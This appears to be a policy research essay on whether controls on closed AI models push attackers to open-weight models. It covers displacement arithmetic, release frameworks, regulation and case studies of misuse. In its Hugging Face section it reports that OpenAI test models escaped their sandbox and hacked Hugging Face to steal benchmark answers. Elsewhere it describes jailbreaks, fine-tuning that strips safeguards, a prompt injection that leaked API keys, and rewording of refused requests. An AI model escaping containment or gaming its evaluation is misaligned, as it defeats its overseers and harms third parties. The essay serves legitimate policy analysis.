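| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.81 | Backfires |
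| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | Helps |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Backfires |

The result depends heavily on p, as the last two rows show. If nobody monitors the closed model, a new control reduces harm even when nine in ten campaigns move and lose little by moving. If the provider already stops 80 percent of campaigns, the same control can increase harm even when far fewer campaigns move. The case for a strict new filter is therefore strongest on a service with poor monitoring. Even the provider has trouble estimating p, because it can count the campaigns it caught but not the ones it missed. Estimating d requires evidence from actual campaigns.

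The inequality also assumes that a stopped campaign is over, but banned attackers can move to open weights too. If they move in the same proportion as blocked attackers and do as much harm there, the harm before the control rises to (1 − p) + p × d × e. The control then backfires only if d × e is greater than 1, so a displaced campaign would have to do more harm than an undisturbed one. In the table's second row, the harm before the control would be 0.94 instead of 0.70, so the control would reduce harm rather than increase it. The worry about driving attackers out of sight is therefore strongest where monitoring ends campaigns for good, for instance because the provider warns victims or helps police make arrests.

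Campaigns differ in size, so d has to measure harm, not just the number of campaigns. Suppose 90 campaigns by amateurs would each do 1 unit of harm and 10 by professionals would each do 20. If the amateurs give up and the professionals all move, 10 percent of the campaigns continue, but they account for 69 percent of the original harm. This matters because the evidence on whether offenders give up comes largely from petty offenders.

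New entrants could make the net effect of controls better or worse. A control may discourage people who would have tried their first campaign on a closed model. But attackers who move may also bring business to criminal hosting services, which could then attract people who had never used AI for crime. After the December 2022 raids, much of the recovery in DDoS attacks came from small new booters.

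Deterrence is a reason to think controls reduce more harm than the inequality suggests. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign while attacks on American targets kept rising. Visible bans and prosecutions might likewise deter people from misusing any model, including an open one. They can also provoke retaliation. Attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled after Dutch police led the action against the booter Webstresser.

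One drawback of driving attackers away is that the provider can no longer gather intelligence from them to share. What Anthropic learned from GTG-1002, for example, may have helped it stop campaigns by other groups.

Controls help less as open-weight models improve. With d at 0.9 and p at 0.3, a control stops helping once e passes about 0.78. A control that reduces harm when a closed model first comes out could therefore increase it some months later, unless defenders have used the time to make the attacks less damaging whichever model attackers use.

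## Whether the release of open weights should be restricted

Developers choose whether to release a model's weights, though Saxe and Uren treat the availability of capable open-weight models as a given. If developers withheld the weights of models with dangerous abilities, an attacker who lost access to a closed model would have fewer capable models to switch to, and controls on closed models would prevent more harm.

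Henry Papadatos, executive director of the non-profit SaferAI, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, thinks open models make defenders stronger, and that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Both have a stake in the question, since SaferAI campaigns for safety and Hugging Face's business is open models.

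Papadatos relies partly on SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, which refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve harmful ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. The two models were only a few months apart in ability, so they differed much more in what an ordinary user could get out of them than in skill. Papadatos, quoted by AlgeriaTech, says "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a similar pattern across several developers, with open-weight models doing worst on safety when they work as agents.

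Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can fix their services once they know about the jailbreaks. Z.ai can do the same for the copy of GLM-5.2 that it hosts, but not for anyone else's copy.

Papadatos also thinks attackers adapt faster. A ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that quickly. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to cover every way in. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Delangue's reply depends on defences being easy to copy. Some defences are, since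 one repair to a popular program protects everybody who installs it. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

### The Hugging Face incident

Delangue's best example comes from his own company. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype. To see the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left off the classifiers that guard its public service. The test machines had no direct connection to the internet and could install software packages only through an internal proxy server.

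To get a better test score, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, so they broke into its systems with stolen credentials and more unknown flaws and took the solutions from its production database.

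Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same events from the victim's side. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. Over a weekend, the intruder collected credentials and spread into several of the company's internal clusters. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events.

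The team first sent the material to closed models through commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from intruders. So the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The model finished the work in hours rather than the usual days, and the stolen credentials recorded in the log never left the company.

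When Hugging Face published this account on July 16, it didn't know who the attacker was or which model had done the work. OpenAI provided that information five days later.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated the incident as a rebuttal of closed developers' claim that open models launch attacks and well-guarded closed models defend against them. The roles were reversed in this case, but OpenAI had removed the attacking models' guardrails for the test, so the incident is poor evidence about the safeguards on its public service. It also provides no evidence about where criminals go when a closed model blocks them. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson. It advised defenders to vet in advance a capable model that they can run themselves, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

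Better vetting could have solved part of the problem. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, under which its models refuse approved defenders less often. If Hugging Face had had that access in July, it might have been able to use a closed model to read the log, but it would still have had to send its credentials to another company. Vetting also leaves some people out. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, says that academics who study attacks find special access much harder to get than those who study defence.

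The incident doesn't settle the disagreement with Papadatos either. Hugging Face needed a model that could analyze attack logs without refusing. It may not have needed one that could write exploits, although the two skills overlap. Hugging Face also had the chips and staff to run a 753-billion-parameter model during a break-in, and his hospital almost certainly doesn't. GLM-5.2 was useful that week because it does what it is asked, which SaferAI counts against it.

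### Why trained-in safeguards come off

Papadatos's rule would hinder defenders less if developers could remove the dangerous part of a model and publish the rest. This is difficult because a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on an enormous body of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves most of that knowledge in place, which is why fine-tuning can undo the refusals.

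Removing an open-weight model's safeguards takes little effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to produce them. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, such as customer service, can also weaken safeguards by accident. A separate filter that screens prompts is even easier to defeat, because the user can leave it off. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts.

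Nor does every attacker need the skill to do this, since amateurs can download a copy that somebody else has already altered.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards so hard to remove that doing so would take an effort closer to that of training the model from scratch. A related method, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge after training. So far, neither works well. Unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than delete it, and researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the erased subject. Even when the knowledge is gone, a user can sometimes restore it by including it in the prompt. Tests of these defences can also overestimate their robustness.

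CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also reports the criticism that some of these methods damage useful abilities, but considers it too early to write them off. Casper and colleagues set developers the modest goal of making safeguards sufficiently laborious to remove, since enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of them. This might help against amateurs, provided nobody more skilled shares a copy with the safeguards already removed.

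Filtering the pretraining data has worked better. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. One filter that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 percent of the computing power that went into training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

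The results depend on what the developer tries to remove. Filtering out a whole field of science seems to leave a lasting gap in a model's abilities, but filtering for a general tendency, such as toxic language, does not. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was also ineffective. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that the user supplies or that it finds with a search tool. This is a particular problem for hacking, because an agent can look up a published flaw as easily as a person can.

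### What developers have done before publishing

A developer's safety framework can govern the decision to publish a model's weights, but it has almost no control over how people use the model afterward. Three developers have handled the decision to publish in different ways.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, tried filtering on a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but kept general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws. A similar version without these measures scored 90.5 percent. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026)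 reports that the previous model scored 33 percent.

The filtered model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the unfiltered model's 9.5 percent. That could matter in a long attack, where failures add up. But filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement. Because Moonshot hasn't published the test, it's hard to know which hacking skills the filtering weakened. An attacker could also try to recover some of them by fine-tuning on the material that was filtered out.

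Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This rules out some releases but still allows the company to publish anything up to the level of the best closed model, which attackers can use only through a monitored service. How much a release helps attackers depends on the best model they can already run without monitoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be far more capable than that model and still be less capable than the best closed one.

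Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, then delayed releasing its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14, 2026, the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. It cited the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 had outscored Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for finding known flaws. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights were released after the two weeks of testing.

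Two weeks is long enough to discover that a model is more dangerous than expected, but it gives defenders very little time. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and the Glasswing experience suggests that maintainers would need many months to deal with a list like that. Stronger controls on the hosted version don't affect downloaded copies, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the published model. The company nevertheless presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

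OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing closed models, and its models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, but neither fact shows that his warning is wrong.

OpenAI had faced the same decision a year before, when it published gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biological and hacking tasks, as they thought a capable attacker would. They then compared it with other open and closed models. This is a better test of an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses harmful requests, because it measures how capable someone could make the model once the refusals are gone.

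The results Zhang gives are for biology. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already available to download, did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing the weights could add some new biological capability, and the company published them.

That decision was defensible because comparable models were already in circulation. But when every developer reasons this way, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and small additions can add up to a large increase in risk even if no developer makes a reckless decision. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically check the cumulative trend.

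### A framework for the decision to publish

They say this in a document published in November 2026, the fullest attempt yet to write a safety framework for open weights. Concordia AI, a social enterprise, wrote it with Z.ai, adapting an earlier framework that had assumed a developer could restrict access to a model, monitor its use and withdraw it if necessary. The new framework covers only models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models.

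Under the proposal, developers would weigh four things: the settings in which people will run the model, the people who might misuse it, its worst-case abilities, and society's capacity to absorb the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the potential harm from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. To estimate the worst-case abilities, developers would test what a well-resourced attacker could get the model to do by fine-tuning it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

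They also conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because a closed developer can give access to a vetted hospital and refuse a known criminal, while published weights are available to everyone. They accept that this threshold might rise later if the open community proves good at finding and fixing threats, which is roughly Delangue's hope.

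The assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions with the safeguards stripped out | Publishes the weights with documentation and basic safety practices |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable with extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted or approved users, or offers only a hosted version while it evaluates the weights |
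| Red | The model crosses a red line, for example on hacking or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

If a model moves into the red zone after publication, the developer can't undo the release, and the framework's only remaining options are responses by the wider community. This is why the yellow zone matters most. GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of how to handle the yellow zone.

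The framework is sensible about what changes when weights become public, but it leaves a lot to the developer. It only makes recommendations, and it calls for a "holistic judgment" without giving a formula or test score to settle close cases. Z.ai helped write it, which is a change from June, when the company had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's next few releases will be better evidence of how much has changed.

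Under the paper's proposal, the strictness of the checks would depend on how a model compares with the closed frontier, with light measures for models well below it. But closed frontier models come with monitoring and refusals, so a model that trails them by a long way may still be the strongest one an attacker can run in private, as GLM-5.2 probably was when it came out. Comparing new releases with the best weights already available to download would identify such a model, which a comparison with the closed frontier might miss.

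### What anyone can control after the download

Once people have the weights, the developer has little influence over how they use them. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but people who upload modified versions often leave those terms out. It can mark the weights or the model's output so that investigators can trace them, but a determined user can usually defeat the marks. It can also monitor its own hosted service for abuse and guess that people with private copies are trying similar things.

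Hosting companies and sharing sites can do more, and Tse and colleagues want them to take on some of a closed developer's work, including checking who their customers are and monitoring use. These measures don't cover self-hosted copies, so the decision to publish is the last point at which a developer can be sure of influencing how those copies are used.

### Public rules that reach open weights

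The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models, whose failures could do widespread harm) must evaluate them, test them against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a developer's duties if it significantly changes the model's abilities or risks. This rule is useful against a business that sells altered models openly in Europe, but it is harder to enforce against an anonymous account that posts a copy with its safeguards removed.

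The United States has less regulation of open-weight releases. The White House's voluntary framework provides for reviews of certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. The Next Web reports that it doesn't so far cover open models, whose release can't be reversed. In August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. This may expose a careless release, but it doesn't set a level of ability at which a developer must keep the weights private.

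The Hugging Face incident also prompted Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on July 23. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* says the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. A developer could not throttle a copy of an open-weight model running on someone else's machine.

China's rules matter more than either country's for the strongest open-weight models, because most of them are Chinese. Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford, notes that China's rules have focused on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic hacking or biological misuse, but this may be changing. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. If the final version treats publishing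 weights as an export, it could directly affect models like GLM-5.3. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### If one country holds back and another publishes

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions would achieve much. He argues in Hall's article that attackers would get comparable abilities from models published elsewhere. Such models already exist, and in August seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight. Stoica also dislikes the prospect of a few companies keeping the most powerful systems to themselves.

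The displacement argument also applies to developers. If OpenAI declines to release a model's weights and Z.ai releases an equally good model a month later, OpenAI's restraint has delayed access to that capability by only a month. But developers are easier to coordinate than attackers. Thousands of people might misuse a model, and any of them can look for a substitute, while only a handful of companies can train an open-weight model near the frontier, and governments know who they are. An agreement among these companies to restrict releases is conceivable, though each would have a commercial reason to break it.

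Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to compete in open-weight models instead of withdrawing. Hedlin argues that a US ban would leave the rest of the world with Chinese models and Washington with nothing to offer in negotiations, but that if both countries published strong models, they could accept the same limits. Hedlin proposes that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Closed developers could also sell the right to train on their models' outputs.

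*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also takes a middle position. It supports openness where developers can manage the risks, and it calls for public investment in dealing with misuse. Neither proposal conflicts with Papadatos's rule, which concerns models with dangerous abilities and allows others to be published.

Hedlin's plan would help ordinary users more than it would hinder attackers. A company choosing a model might well prefer a safe American one, but a criminal will pick whichever works best for crime. The plan limits misuse only if Chinese developers adopt the same methods, and those methods don't yet work reliably against hacking. Any agreement would also come too late for GLM-5.3, whose weights have been public since the end of August.

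## Whether misuse campaigns have moved to open-weight models

Attackers can now download strong open-weight models, and some already use them. That alone doesn't mean controls on closed models pushed them there, since someone who chose DeepSeek for its price would have chosen it no matter how strictly Anthropic and OpenAI policed their services.

Who runs the model also matters. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but it also sells access to the same models on its own servers, where it could still close a hacker's account.

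### CopyCop

CopyCop is a Russian propaganda network that publishes fake local news. In 2024 researchers suspected it of using OpenAI's technology to write its articles. By September 2025 it was very likely running its own models, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). These were probably versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other people had altered to stop them refusing requests. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely operates the sites, with support from the Moscow-based Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

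Much of the evidence comes from the network's carelessness. Its articles sometimes included remarks the model had addressed to its user. One article, from February 2025, gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023, which is close to that of a small Llama model. A web address linked to Dougan had a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models. Dougan also told French television that he ran his own models, and the footage showed a script that called Ollama, which runs models on the user's own machine. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he mentioned an "uncensored" Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune it on.

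Together these are strong evidence of self-hosting. Recorded Future's identification of the exact model is more of a guess. It named two candidates, both with 8 billion parameters, largely because they were the most popular uncensored versions of the model that seemed to fit.

The Washington Post and the US Treasury both linked the GRU to the funding of Dougan's servers. The Post reported in October 2024 that the CopyCop network was using self-hosted models, five months after Recorded Future first described the network. CopyCop therefore moved to open-weight models early, when the best ones were much weaker than they are now.

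It is harder to establish whether OpenAI's controls caused the move. The motive Recorded Future documents is Dougan's dislike of what Western models wrote. He told the round table that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, and that Russia needed to train models without Western bias. A developer's training shapes both a model's slant and its refusals, so his complaint is partly about safeguards, but that differs from losing an account. If OpenAI had also cut the network off, CopyCop would be a clear example of displacement. A network with GRU money also had an obvious reason to keep its prompts off an American company's servers, whether or not the company was blocking them.

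Recorded Future judged that CopyCop's methods had improved only marginally, and counted self-hosting among the improvements. It thought the uncensored models were probably worse at following instructions, which can happen when a model's refusals are removed. Some published articles included model output about difficulty producing JSON, a structured format that a website can process automatically. The French advertising agency that Anthropic banned had instructed Claude to use the same format and published thousands of articles that way.

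The handicap doesn't seem to have hurt CopyCop much. It set up at least 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025 and began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Its stories regularly drew high engagement from real people because pro-Russian influencers spread them, while the French agency's sites attracted few real readers. A small model was good enough for rewriting news. If controls on closed models did push CopyCop onto an open-weight one, they prevented very little harm.

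### The hacker who used DeepSeek

In July 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks described a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had used DeepSeek for much of the work of an attack. The hacker sent instructions over the messaging service Telegram to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that let the model search the internet and run commands. One recovered session, from May 7, shows how far the model got by itself.

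The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public attack program, found 84 installations and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it depended on a setting the target lacked. The agent then dropped Langflow as not worth more effort, compared ten families of products, and chose n8n, a popular automation tool with more than 25,000 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them and found three that were outdated. The n8n attack needed an upload form that didn't require a login, and the agent couldn't find one. It tried more than 50 other targets, also without success.

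The hacker did all the confirmed damage by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Palo Alto Networks still considers the part of the operation that DeepSeek ran a serious warning, since less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable.

This is the published case with the best evidence that a control influenced the choice of model. The hacker had also set up Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and hid both behind a third-party proxy. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. When the attempts continued, its systems flagged and disabled an account OpenAI believes belonged to the campaign. Palo Alto Networks concludes that such controls "likely" led the hacker to choose the most permissive model.

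The hacker may have had other reasons for using DeepSeek. Palo Alto Networks also thinks the hacker was trying out different models, having configured four other Chinese ones (Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax). The recorded use of Claude Code consisted of ten entries, mostly connection checks. The hacker also used DeepSeek for a separate project, a feed that picked out promising new software flaws, so familiarity may have played a part. Palo Alto Networks doesn't say when OpenAI disabled the account, so this could have happened before or after the DeepSeek session in May.

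The hacker may also have kept using closed models to some extent. Codex, a closed model, had full access to the folders where the hacker developed attack programs. The chat logs are missing, so what it did there is unknown, but Palo Alto Networks found the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks notable. Codex may therefore have helped with the attacks that worked, whereas DeepSeek contributed to ones that failed.

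The hacker sent the requests directly to DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek could still have noticed the campaign and stopped it. If OpenAI's controls did push the hacker away, it was to a less strict provider. Withholding DeepSeek's weights would have made no difference, because the hacker never ran a copy of the model.

In August 2026, researchers at Accenture and Google Cloud said that guardrails were driving groups to open models. The Zhuhai case fits that claim better than CopyCop does, but a single hacker with several possible motives is weak evidence of a general trend.

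### Attack software that works with any model

Evidence about larger numbers of attackers comes from ARTEX, an open-source program that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. A developer published it in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) links it to the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of those customers' clients. In some intrusions, attackers went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

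ARTEX has no model of its own, so its user can connect it to Claude, GPT or one of several Chinese models. On installations that attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The FBI attributes this to their mix of ability, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when the user presents the work as a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a client's systems).

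That is the broadest published evidence that attackers favour open-weight models for running intrusions. It covers many users of a popular tool, whereas CopyCop and the Zhuhai hacker are individual cases. But only one of the three reasons concerns safeguards. Price might explain most of the preference, especially since the penetration-test story had also worked on closed models, as when GTG-1002 told it to Claude. The alert also doesn't separate newcomers from people who had switched, and attackers who never tried Claude or GPT weren't displaced from them.

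The alert also leaves unclear who was running the models. ARTEX can run on an attacker's server while its requests go to DeepSeek's servers, as they did in Zhuhai. Over 1,600 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet in early November, but their operators weren't necessarily hosting the models themselves.

(The developer withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on October 8, after reports of abuse. Copies and modified versions were still circulating a month later, along with a paid edition.)

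Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 16, 2026), the most recent large survey of attackers' AI use, includes a campaign that mixed open and closed models. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. It monitors widely used software for security updates and compares the code before and after each one to identify the flaw it fixed. It then writes an attack and launches it against systems that haven't been updated, without anyone approving the steps. The stolen data suggested that the attackers were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

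Exploit_agent used several frontier models as well as models running locally. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a comment in a configuration file labelled the keys for the AI services as "auto-exploitation" keys. The operator could evidently run models locally but still wanted closed ones. The local models may not have been good enough for every step, or the operator may have wanted a backup in case a provider cut off a key.

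Deepwatch, a security company, describes a similar mixture in a campaign by suspected Chinese state hackers against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The hackers used DeepSeek's V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to execute commands. They may not have used Claude itself, since Claude Code also works with other companies' models. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on Google's September findings, describes another attacker who used a tool called CC Switch to move between Claude, Gemini and Codex. All three are closed, so this attacker could have lost access to one without having to switch to an open-weight model.

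The displaced share is harder to apply to mixed campaigns because it treats each campaign as having either moved or stopped. If a provider blocks one of exploit_agent's keys, the campaign may continue with one fewer model. It would then be more useful to measure how much slower or less successful the campaign became.

Growth in AI-assisted crime also makes the trend hard to read. In an earlier edition of its tracker, from May, Google described attackers moving to industrial-scale use of AI. When the total is rising that quickly, the number of campaigns on open-weight models can multiply even if no attacker switches from a closed model.

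### Attackers who stay with closed models

Some attackers go to considerable trouble to keep using closed models. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing company data and demanding payment to keep it private. The criminals stole API keys for AI services during their intrusions and used one of the keys for about three weeks to run further attacks, including a break-in at a French retail chain.

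Another criminal, a Russian speaker whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020, targeted AI companies. The attacker planted instructions in material that one company's automated testing system would read, which caused the system to reveal keys for several providers' models. The attacker immediately switched to those keys, and later used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated aim was access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but more than a dozen attempts to get it failed.

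An attacker satisfied with a downloadable model doesn't need to do any of this. Stolen keys also offer some of the advantages of self-hosting, because the key's owner pays the bill and gets the blame. The attacker needs no expensive chips and gets a better model. But the key stops working once Anthropic or the owner notices the theft and revokes it.

Several propagandists also stayed on closed models. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but people working for three Iranian state propaganda institutions got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location, and registered with foreign phone numbers. Someone in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate fake political news in batches. Both operations wanted large amounts of text, which CopyCop was getting from a small Llama model, so they could probably have hosted a model themselves. They may have found it easier to open new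 accounts.

When Claude refused a request, the users Anthropic describes tended to reword it. The Russian behind a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude recognised one document as political defamation. Rewording takes little effort, and an attacker who succeeds with it has little reason to look for another model. But Anthropic can't see the requests that people took to other models, so its cases may overstate how often users stayed with Claude.

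While the GRU was reportedly paying for CopyCop's servers, a group whose activity matches that of the Russian state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard was using Claude for espionage. Its agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until they didn't. Such a group could probably have afforded to host its own model. It may have stayed with Claude because rewriting malware needs a stronger model than rewriting news does, though two cases can't establish that.

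### What the larger samples show

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts gives a broader picture of the people who stayed on closed models. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk by who the user was, how much the model helped and how much harm could result. Between the first and second halves of the year ending March 2026, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 percent. Eighty percent of the users had misused Claude Code, which suggests that they valued an agent that could do the work rather than only give advice.

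The remaining accounts looked more dangerous over time, whereas one might expect the opposite if Anthropic's controls had been driving away the most dangerous users. But the average risk would also have risen if low-risk users had left for open-weight models, which are easily capable of writing simple malware. Better detection may have contributed to the increase too, as the researchers acknowledge. The study ended three months before GLM-5.2 came out, so it can't show what attackers did once they had an open-weight agent of that quality.

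Cisco's logs of attackers' prompts are more recent. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* sorts the prompts into three broad uses: writing malicious software, expanding criminal operations, and looking for flaws, often to claim the rewards that companies pay for reporting them. Skill varied widely within each group. The logs show that plenty of attackers still got useful work out of closed models in the summer of 2026, but they leave out people who ran their own tools, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of all attackers did.

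The seller of Xanthorox, a criminal AI product, had a commercial reason to use open weights, having advertised it as an independent model for hackers, free of any big company's control. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox actually relied on jailbroken commercial models. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Gemini was one of them and was combined with open-source hacking tools.

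Customers evidently wanted a private model, or the seller wouldn't have advertised one. Yet the seller found it easier or more profitable to trick Google's model than to host an open one. This counts against Saxe's forecast that criminals will sell hosted access to open-weight models, at least for early 2026, though the economics may have changed since then. The group that advertised cheap Claude access secretly supplied a different model, so there is also demand for Claude's name. Both frauds make criminal advertisements unreliable evidence of which models criminals use.

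### How each case came to light

Self-hosted models leave no provider records to search, so most of what is known about their misuse comes from attackers' mistakes. Dougan's network accidentally published stray output from its model. In Zhuhai, the agent started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which exposed the whole operation, including its tools, keys and logs, to anyone who found the server. Google learned about exploit_agent from a server that its operator had left open.

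| Case | Model and host | How outsiders learned of it | Evidence that a control caused a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Uncensored Llama 3, very likely self-hosted | Stray text in articles, a login page and Dougan's own statements | Dougan's complaints about Western bias |
| Zhuhai hacker | DeepSeek, on its developer's service | The agent exposed the hacker's files | OpenAI refused requests and disabled an account, at an unknown date |
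| ARTEX users | Mostly DeepSeek Flash, host unclear | Researchers examined attackers' installations | Weak guardrails are one of three reasons the FBI gives |
| Exploit_agent | Several closed models and several local ones | An exposed server | None known |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Claude, partly through stolen keys | Anthropic's investigation | They stayed with Claude |
| Xanthorox | Gemini and other commercial models | Google's investigation | The seller stayed with closed models |

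Counting published cases will therefore understate self-hosting. Suppose a fraction s of all campaigns are self-hosted, investigators discover a fraction v of those, and providers discover a fraction u of the campaigns on closed models. Self-hosted campaigns then make up this share of the known cases:

s × v / (s × v + (1 − s) × u).

If half of all campaigns were self-hosted, and investigators found 2 percent of these while providers found 20 percent of the rest, only about 9 percent of known cases would be self-hosted. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Without them, a small number of known self-hosted cases is compatible with either a great deal of hidden use or very little.

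Changes over time are somewhat more informative than totals. If the two detection rates stayed the same, a doubling in the ratio of detected self-hosted cases to detected closed-model cases would mean that the true ratio had doubled too. But the rates probably change. Anthropic updates its detection after each investigation, which should reveal more closed-model cases. Autonomous agents can also expose their operators in new ways, as happened to the Zhuhai hacker, and that would make self-hosting appear to grow faster than it did.

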